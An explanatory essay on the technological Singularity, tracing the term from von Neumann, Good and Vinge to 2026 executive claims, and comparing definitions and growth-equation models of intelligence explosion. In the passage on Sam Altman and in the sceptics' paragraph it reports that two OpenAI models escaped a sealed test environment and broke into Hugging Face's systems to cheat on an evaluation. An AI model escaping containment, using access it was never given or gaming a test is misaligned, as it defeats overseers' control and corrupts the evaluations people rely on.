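# Does the Singularity describe new forms of intelligence that biological evolution never produced?

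## What the Singularity is and why biology enters the debate

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and people's present models of the future fail. Forecasters usually assume that humans will continue to invent things and make decisions. According to the idea, once something more intelligent takes over that work, human history is no longer much of a guide. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a usable answer. For example, 1/x has no value when x is zero, and the equations of general relativity break down at the centre of a black hole.

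Biology has been part of the idea of the Singularity for most of its history. Before people built computers, evolution was, as far as anyone knows, the only process that had produced intelligence, so it is the only precedent for the arrival of a new kind of mind. The main advocates of the Singularity drew on evolution, but they did not all draw the same lessons from it.

### History of the term

The earliest source is *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology and of changes in human life. The trend, he wrote, seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life in its familiar form could not go on. Ulam put the previous remark in quotation marks as von Neumann's own words, but not this one,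 so it is uncertain which of the two men chose the term. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function does not approach any value, not even infinity. Ulam may have meant this or may have used the term only for its sound. His sentence about the singularity concerns technical progress in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

The idea of the Singularity is older than the term. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

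The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the debate with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building it early.

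Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His first article on the idea appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". For Vinge, this was partly a professional problem, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In the 2001 interview, Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both expected an unknowable future, but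 Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human.

The fuller statement is a talk that Vinge gave in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
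- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- connections between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vinge based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that it might never happen, for instance if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed.

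Vinge relied heavily on biology in that essay. He called the coming change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" and supported the comparison by arguing that humans solve problems far faster than other animals. For what would happen a month or two after the event, he said he had only analogies, and he again gave the rise of humankind. Yet he also wrote that a creature built from scratch might be more benign "than one based on fang and talon", because it would lack the evolutionary baggage that makes humans see competition as deadly. He thus used evolution as a precedent for the new minds while suggesting that they might be free of its influence, and he did not say how the two ideas fit together.

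Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares these dates with the claims of today's executives. Kurzweil bases his argument mainly on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one takes over and grows faster, so the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini recount that he traces this curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang through living things, brains capable of abstract thought and human tools, and on to the Singularity. He therefore treats evolution and engineering as earlier and later stages of one process, rather than as merely analogous.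 Many critics respond that his argument is closer to religion than to science.

### Who said in 2026 that it had begun

For decades the Singularity was a topic for futurists. In 2026 the heads of large AI companies began applying the word to their own products, most of which are built on language models. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text of its own, such as a letter of complaint to a landlord. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) describes an agent called OpenClaw, which manages its user's calendar, shops online and sends messages.

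Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and founder of the AI company xAI, said on the *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity" (LaPresse, 7 January 2026). He compared it to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. On 31 January, after agents running on OpenClaw had begun posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, he wrote slightly more cautiously that this was "just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma notes that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts. By late July Musk was again saying, "We are in the Singularity."

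Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that on his interpretation the word "means the era that we're in", and that 2026 felt like the beginning because agents had started to work. The two remarks do not quite match, because the first implies that the singularity is still ahead. Hassabis repeated the image in a conversation at Stanford in June, saying that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

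Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes him as adding, "I've been waiting for this my whole life." A year earlier, in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity", he had described a gradual transformation in which each new ability soon becomes routine. His podcast remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

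Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential" to "the Singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also writes of "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He seems to avoid "the Singularity" because it implies too sudden a change. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay discussed on the review site BrothersJudd, he used the term for a world that superior intelligence transforms almost instantly, and he rejected that picture as a false extreme. He is nearly as bullish as the others about the technology itself, and writes that the country of geniuses will probably exist if current trends hold for another year or two.

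These statements are good evidence of how the word is now used but weaker evidence that the event has happened, because the speakers sell AI and some have missed earlier predictions. Electrek (2026) points out that Musk predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term, as far as he knows. This is a little unfair to Hassabis and Musk, who each explained it briefly, but the phrase "the era that we're in" could describe any era. Marcus considers "foothills" the safer claim.

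Sceptics do not share a definition either. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face break-in fell short of a Singularity because the models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. In his view, a Singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. Vinge's definition requires only greater-than-human intelligence, which a system could have while working on a task someone else had set.

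### The biological vocabulary

Axios describes the Singularity as the moment when machines begin "accelerating their own evolution". In everyday speech, "evolution" can mean any gradual change. Biologists use the word more narrowly, and four of their terms matter for judging whether AI resembles anything that evolved.

Natural selection changes a population when its members vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce more or less because of those traits. When a patient takes an antibiotic, a few bacteria may survive because of a chance mutation. Their descendants inherit it and multiply, and eventually the drug no longer works, though no bacterium planned this. Engineers at least partly plan when they replace one AI model with a better one, so it is not obvious that the term "natural selection" covers both cases.

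Skills, ideas and institutions also change as people learn them, alter them and pass them on, a process called cultural evolution. For example, a daughter learns a bread recipe from her father, cuts the baking time to suit her oven and gives the new version to a friend. Cultural evolution produced the text that language models learn from, so these models have inherited a great deal from humans even though they have no biological ancestors.

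A major evolutionary transition is a change in how life is organised or passes on information, often the joining of separate units into a new individual. For example, the distant ancestors of animals were single cells that each reproduced on their own. A human skin cell now divides and dies as part of a body, and only the body as a whole reproduces. Vinge's networks that "wake up" would resemble this kind of transition, and so might a large society of agents, if its members came to depend on one another as cells do.

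Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses light onto a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most simple patches of light-sensitive cells. A machine that faces the same problems as an animal might likewise solve them in a similar way, despite its different origin.

This history raises the questions of whether AI is like anything that evolved, and whether calling its arrival a Singularity presupposes an answer. The first has no single yes or no answer, because a machine might resemble a living thing in what it can do but differ from it in how it came about. The second is awkward for anyone who, like Vinge, compares AI's arrival to the rise of humankind and also says that old models of the future will fail. The rise of humankind is a poor guide to what AI will do if AI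 has no precedent among evolved minds, but if it is a good guide, then at least one old model still works.

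## The separate claims made under the name Singularity

Two people who disagree about whether the Singularity is coming may be thinking of different events. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking people to criticise only Vinge's version. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks that September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

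Vinge reduced his idea to two points. A few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He used this wording in his replies to the commentators and again in a post of 16 September, which survives in a selection of posts by Finney (1998) and other members of the list. The claim is weaker than the one in his 1993 essay, which called the event a point where "our old models must be discarded", because progress could become harder to understand and still leave some of the old models useful.

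He deliberately left the form of the later world open, writing in the September post that it was "not at all specified or restricted". He also denied that anything would become infinite, and agreed with a critic that the worst thing about the word "singularity" was that it suggested something would. He had chosen the word to suggest a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated one.

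The two points also left open how fast the change would be. Vinge allowed for a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff or no Singularity at all. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) roughly estimated that a soft takeoff would last years, and said people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He hoped for a soft takeoff because it would be much safer. But when he ranked the possibilities in 1998, he put a "very hard takeoff" first and no Singularity second, on the grounds that programmers would never learn to manage complexity.

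### Three ways of dividing the concept

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, found at least three things that writers meant by "the singularity". Verticality is a point at which technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence, as he defined it there, is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superhuman AI arrives and technology develops extremely fast, but people can still predict a fair amount, then either no Singularity has happened, or one has happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but wanted people to settle it to avoid talking past one another.

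In his replies, Vinge described Verticality as only a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He kept a milder form of Unpredictability in the definition, although he still intuitively favoured the stronger one.

Anders Sandberg, who studies future technologies, divided the concept differently, into three ideas. In the Transcension, people become something "completely different and unknowable" by augmenting themselves or by uploading, which is running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. The Inflexion Point is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve of progress, so unlike the other two ideas, it implies that progress will later slow down. The Prediction Horizon is the date after which the world becomes too strange for people to predict or understand much about it. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of these ideas, because people use it to end discussions and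 because it makes them feel helpless.

The division that people cite most often comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

- **Accelerating Change.** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, from which people can work out fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive.
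- **Event Horizon.** The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has so far produced all social and technical progress, and that the result will be stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a greater intelligence will do without being at least as intelligent. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play as well as Deep Blue.
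- **Intelligence Explosion.** The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. With an average of 1.1, ten improvements would lead to eleven more and then to about twelve. With an average of 0.9, the process would die out.

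Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Under the core claims, if technology speeds up its own progress, it may reach the stage of improving minds sooner. The better minds would speed up technology again, and their world would probably be stranger than one that humans had made alone.

The strong claims are harder to reconcile. Yudkowsky describes a forecaster who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon, because the prediction requires outguessing a superior mind. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion, because the old rate of progress should no longer apply once minds run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does not spell out a conflict between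 those two strong claims, but they are in at least some tension, because someone who says that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits has already predicted something about a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

People do not fit neatly into the schools. Yudkowsky put Vinge in the Event Horizon school, but Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, considers him equally a member of the Intelligence Explosion school. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses the term in several senses. Sandberg found nine senses in the literature, though he thought the major groups were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. These groups are close to Yudkowsky's schools. Sandberg added that a singularity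 in any of the nine senses might be local or global, and might happen on the timescale of computers or of history.

### What the definitions require

The following table compares the main definitions, and two more that Danaylov quotes, on five assumptions that readers often bring to the word. In 2005, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The futurist John Smart expects a permanent "phase change" in which local technology comes to develop itself, to surpass human minds or to improve itself almost instantly. "No" means that the Singularity, in that sense, could happen without the assumed feature, whether or not the author expected it to.

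| Definition | Sudden change? | Infinite growth? | Unknowability? | A single mind? | A mind unlike any evolved one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | Implied, with no timescale | No | No | No | In origin only |
| Vinge: two points of 1998 | No | No | In a mild form | No | No |
| Kurzweil: 2005 definition | Fast, but over a period | No | No | No | No |
| Smart: phase change | Yes, in kind | No | No; Smart rejects it | No | No |
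| Bostrom: Verticality | Yes, in speed | No | No | No | No |
| Bostrom: Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | In origin only |
| Bostrom: Unpredictability | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sandberg: Transcension | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sandberg: Inflexion Point | No | No; growth slows | No | No | No |
| Sandberg: Prediction Horizon | No | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Yudkowsky: strong Accelerating Change | No | No | No; it needs predictability | No | No |
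| Yudkowsky: strong Event Horizon | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky: strong Intelligence Explosion | Yes | No; physics sets limits | No | No | No |
| Sandberg: infinite progress | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Only "infinite progress", the last of Sandberg's nine meanings, requires infinite growth, and Sandberg says few people, if any, find it plausible. He complains that the word "Singularity" has nonetheless led critics to assume every version involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss the whole idea as physically impossible.

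No definition requires a single mind. Good's argument starts with one machine, but that machine designs others, and Vinge included networks of computers and people. In a 1997 definition that Danaylov quotes, Bostrom said a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or "cultured cortical tissue" (brain tissue grown in a laboratory).

That last possibility matters for any comparison with evolution, because brain tissue evolved. Only the Transcension requires a mind unlike any evolved one, and even that mind might start out human. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superhuman AI would differ from animals because people would have built them, but they might still think in familiar ways. An upload is the clearest example of a built mind that would. Vinge accepted uploads as a weak form of superhumanity. They would think faster than people but gain little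 else unless someone altered the "original blueprint". So by his definition, the Singularity could begin with a mind whose design came almost entirely from evolution.

One entry on Sandberg's list of nine is a phase transition, meaning a shift to a new form of organisation. One version of it resembles the major evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular organisms. Someone who uses "Singularity" in this sense is predicting another event of a kind that has already happened in evolution.

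The physicist Michael Nielsen noticed a further assumption, that superintelligent AI would take over every area in which people care about being dominant. He compared humans with bacteria. Each has a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and neither has had to give way for the other to succeed. Vinge found the comparison especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans might live side by side.

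### Three test cases

If AI improved steadily for fifty years and ended up far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, with no single year standing out, Vinge would call this a Singularity with a soft takeoff. It would fit Bostrom's Superintelligence claim, but not Verticality unless technology also sped up enormously, and it would probably refute the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, thought that great improvements in intelligence might well take decades or even centuries. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he wrote. He and Vinge could therefore agree about every event in those fifty years and still disagree about whether the Singularity had occurred.

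The philosopher David Thorstad describes the Singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents. The fifty-year case fits this description if he means a change in kind, since people would no longer be the most capable thinkers, but not if he means a jump in level or growth rate. Vinge's soft takeoff also makes it hard to refute the claim, made by Altman and others, that the Singularity has already begun, because Vinge allowed for disagreement about when it started.

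Growth could become very fast without anyone building or becoming a superhuman mind. For example, factories might assemble cheap goods atom by atom, and the economy might double every year. This could count as Verticality, and it seems to fit Kurzweil's definition, which mentions the pace and depth of change but not minds. Vinge would not call it a Singularity. He expected that without superintelligence, the tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off. Bostrom had considered almost the same case and did not expect a Singularity either. This is slightly odd, because he had just listed Verticality as a separate meaning, but he may have doubted that the growth would be fast enough.

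Definitions that leave out minds can also cover past economic changes. Sandberg observes that Hanson's model of economic history, in which the economy has shifted several times to a much faster rate of growth, implies that there have already been several singularities. If farming and industry both count, the word no longer has anything to do with new kinds of intelligence.

In the third case, people gradually improve themselves, with better brain implants and gene therapies in each generation, until the average person far surpasses today's geniuses. Vinge included this route from 1993 onward, and Yudkowsky uses brain–computer interfaces as his example of the feedback loop. Bostrom's Superintelligence excludes it on a strict reading of "artificial".

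Whether a development passes the Prediction Horizon depends on who is trying to predict it. People today might find the final generation baffling, even if each generation might understand its children fairly well. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More notes that a prediction horizon need not be a specific date. Alexander Chislenko, who also took part in the 1998 discussion, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought that for most people, civilisation had already become unpredictable.

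Enhancement is also the case in which the new minds would most clearly be products of evolution. In 2005 Vinge found it attractive, partly because enhanced researchers might keep up with events as a runaway approached. But he took seriously an objection from his friend Mike Gannis, who feared that enhanced people would keep their evolutionary baggage. Vinge had written in 1993 that a mind built from scratch would lack this baggage.

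### Hanson's charge of vagueness

Hanson was disappointed with the two-point version. He replied to Vinge's post the same day, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would change afterwards, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge would not defend them. A few days earlier, Hanson had complained that many people foresaw big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress.

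This is nearly right as a description of the two points. Hardly anyone would deny that minds far better than ours would change the world a great deal. The points specify no speed or mechanism, and it is hard to say what would refute them. Even if superhuman intelligence never came, that would not refute them, because Vinge called it only plausible. Yudkowsky's essay rejected the Inflexion Point as a school of thought because it was only a definition, with no separate premises and conclusions. Vinge's version does a little better by that test, since it moves from the existence of superhuman minds to progress that people would understand less well, but the two points alone do not explain why one should lead to the other.

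*What is the Singularity?*, on the website Transpolitica, offers a possible reply by arguing that people can expect profound change without being able to predict its details. This is true and shows that the idea is coherent, but it does not really answer Hanson, because "profound change" is about as vague as "big changes".

The charge is less fair to the rest of what Vinge wrote. He expected great speed because humans can try things out in their heads, which is much faster than waiting for natural selection, and machines could run such simulations faster still. This argument was specific enough for Hanson to challenge. He pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of brains, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without speeding up progress very much. Finney, a regular contributor to the list, replied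 that computers might still be too weak to make a noticeable difference. They didn't settle the question, but they were at least arguing about the same claim.

Vinge also described signs that would count for or against a coming Singularity. If large software projects kept failing, he would suspect that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware, so that a millionfold gain in hardware would bring only twice the benefit of a thousandfold gain. He did not present this as a real law. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would point towards the Singularity, and so would a shift from conventional software engineering to less predictable, "biological" methods. If that shift happened, he guessed in 1998, people might best describe the most powerful systems of ten or fifteen years later in animal terms.

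But none of these signs is part of the two-point definition, and other people have used the same word for different predictions. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI risk, calls the word's use inconsistent and reports that people who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI to act as intended, no longer use it much. Vinge met this problem as early as 1982, when an audience member at an AI conference told him that one version, in which people and their machines gradually merge into a larger whole, had probably happened centuries ago.

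## Discontinuity: jumps, acceleration and infinite growth

Most people picture the Singularity as a sudden break, but those who define it rarely specify what kind of break they mean. AI might jump far ahead of schedule in a single month. It might instead start improving at a faster rate and sustain it, without a jump in any one month. Its growth might follow a formula that reaches infinity on a certain date. Or AI might become a new kind of thing while improving no faster than before. People use "discontinuity" for all four, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

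### Four kinds of break

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years it puts a record ahead of its earlier trend. If a record rises by one unit a year for decades and then by thirty-one units in one year, it is thirty years ahead. The group found ten events in the history of technology that each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. One was the first atomic bomb, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives. Jumps of this size are therefore possible but rare. The same gain also counts as a larger jump where earlier progress was slower, because the earlier trend would have taken more years to produce it.

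AI has had smaller jumps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses a more general capability score to estimate that the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about 12 hours to 87 hours in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. That is over six months more progress than the trend would have produced. If Anthropic simply trained a larger model than usual, later models could return to the old rate of growth from a higher starting point.

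The growth rate can also rise without a jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run, but he saw no very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, half the original estimate of seven. At the newer rate, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate.

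A change in kind may involve neither a jump nor an acceleration in performance. In 1975 an engineer at Kodak built a digital camera that took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels. It was a new kind of camera, but its pictures were much worse than those of any film camera in the shops, so a graph of the best picture quality available would not have shown the change.

In a mathematical singularity, a formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The curve accelerates smoothly up to that date, without a jump, and the thing that grows need not change in kind. The growth rate keeps rising, whereas it settled at a new level when industry replaced farming.

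### The growth equation

One equation covers most of these cases:

dx/dt = k·x^p

The variable x is the size or ability of whatever is growing, and dx/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the initial speed, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the current value of x. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p, but the curves for different values of p soon separate.

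| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 0.5, the solution is x = (1 + 0.05t)², and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With p = 1, growth is exponential, with x = e^(0.1t), and every doubling takes about 7 years. With p = 2, growth is hyperbolic, with x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years, and at t = 10 the formula divides by zero.

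Any p above 1 makes x infinite after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. With p = 1.1 that takes a century. After the first ten years x would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 under ordinary exponential growth, and anyone with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell the two apart. This is a serious problem for people who hope to recognise an approaching singularity from a graph.

When AI improves AI, x stands for how good the AI is, and p reflects two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, which raises p, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, so p falls as each further improvement takes more work. At p = 1, AI improves by the same percentage every year. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The exponent can also change. While people do nearly all the research, its speed depends mainly on their number and equipment, so x has little effect on its own growth. That effect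 strengthens as AI takes over the work.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require p to exceed 1. Yudkowsky modeled it on a chain reaction in which each improvement sets off slightly more than one other. If every round takes equally long, growth is exponential, so it can be extremely fast but never reaches infinity.

### The population that was due to become infinite in 2026

Hyperbolic growth has already had one famous test. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, published a formula for the world's population in the journal *Science*. They fitted it to 24 estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958:

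N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula solves the growth equation with p just above 2. When t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the denominator becomes zero and the population infinite. The three researchers put the uncertainty in this date at about five and a half years either way.

Most animals compete harder as they become more crowded, so their numbers level off, as happens with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose a different equation for humans because people can communicate, which they suggested lets a large population act as a coalition against nature. More people would then mean better technology and living conditions, and hence even faster growth. The equation fit the data well, with a typical error of about 7%. Time magazine reported that year that von Foerster did not expect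 people to multiply to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. In the paper, he and his colleagues called for birth control and proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the average family to slightly more than two children.

For decades the forecast did well. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. Soon afterwards it fell behind. The formula gives nearly 7 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion, and about 11 billion for 2010, when there were 7 billion. It gives about 205 billion for the first day of 2026, but the world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November that year.

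*End of the world in 2026?* blames the failure on the model's lack of any limit on resources, but that does not fit well with what happened. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people had fewer children, and the fall began in some of the richest and best-fed countries. Worldwide, women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have a little over two, roughly the family size that the paper had recommended. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, more convincingly argues that technology kept advancing, but a larger and richer population stopped producing proportionally more people, and therefore more inventors. Nothing in two thousand years of data had shown that this would happen.

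Alexander adds that AI might restore the loop, because it could turn money into researchers without anyone having to raise more people. If so, the population forecast is a reason to distrust the curve but only a weak argument against the mechanism.

### Objections to runaway growth

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, objected that adding a simple resistive term to the equation removes any singularity. He meant that nothing works perfectly and that power supplies fail. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* similarly adds a limiting term to the 1960 equation, and the corrected model can fit the later population figures reasonably well.

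Benford was right that a resistive term prevents infinite growth, but it may still leave room for a great deal of growth. Suppose that the p = 2 equation becomes dx/dt = 0.1x² − 0.001x³. The negative term hardly matters at first, but it grows faster than the positive one and stops all growth at x = 100. Still, x reaches 10 after a little over nine years and then grows fivefold, to 50, in about another year. To people living through it, that might feel much like the original curve. We can therefore learn little from Benford's objection until someone estimates how large the term is and when it starts to matter.

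Hanson's objection is about p itself. People look for the easiest and most valuable improvements first, so the ones left are harder, and this would also apply to a machine redesigning itself. A smarter machine is better at finding improvements, but the remaining improvements may get harder faster than the machine gets smarter. Good's argument shows that a loop exists, but not which effect is larger.

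Thorstad develops this argument in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this would require very fast growth for a long time, and that its defenders have not given nearly enough evidence for such an unusual claim. Besides diminishing returns, he points to bottlenecks, because if one step of a process cannot go faster, speeding up the others helps less and less. He also mentions physical limits and argues that exponential growth in inputs such as computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance.

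His evidence for diminishing returns includes work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law. They found that keeping up the doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whether this undermines theories of runaway improvement depends on what one compares it with.

### Three feedback loops in AI development

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, make that comparison for AI. They work with Forethought, a research organisation that studies how AI might transform society. They divide Good's loop into three:

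- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and other programs that make better AI.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better computer chips, which then train and run better AI.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, mine the raw materials and run the whole supply chain.

They expect AI to take over software first, since the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Software also has the shortest delays. Training a new top model takes about three months, while adopting new chip technology takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. These delays make Vinge's takeoff of under 100 hours look unlikely, at least at the start. Some improvements, such as further training of an existing model, take much less than three months, and AI might shorten the other delays too.

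Progress accelerates only if doubling the input to a loop more than doubles its output. Suppose a company uses AI to do its research, and doubling the research effort makes the AI software more than twice as efficient. The company can then do more than twice as much research in the next round, so the next doubling takes less time. If the software becomes less than twice as efficient, each round takes longer than the last and progress slows.

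This condition fits the growth equation. Let E be the total research effort so far, and suppose that software quality x doubles r times whenever E doubles, so that x = E^r. If AI does all the research, E grows at a rate proportional to x. Then dx/dt is proportional to x^(2 − 1/r), so p = 2 − 1/r, which equals 1 when r = 1.

The estimates of r are too uncertain to settle the matter. For software, Davidson and colleagues give a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate makes p about 1.17, which produces mild acceleration. If software improved by 10% a year at the start, as in the table above, the curve would take sixty years to reach infinity. AI software has improved much faster than that, so the same exponent could bring a rapid takeoff. Across the range of r, p runs from −0.5, where progress slows sharply, to about 1.7, which is close to the doomsday curve.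 Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50%.

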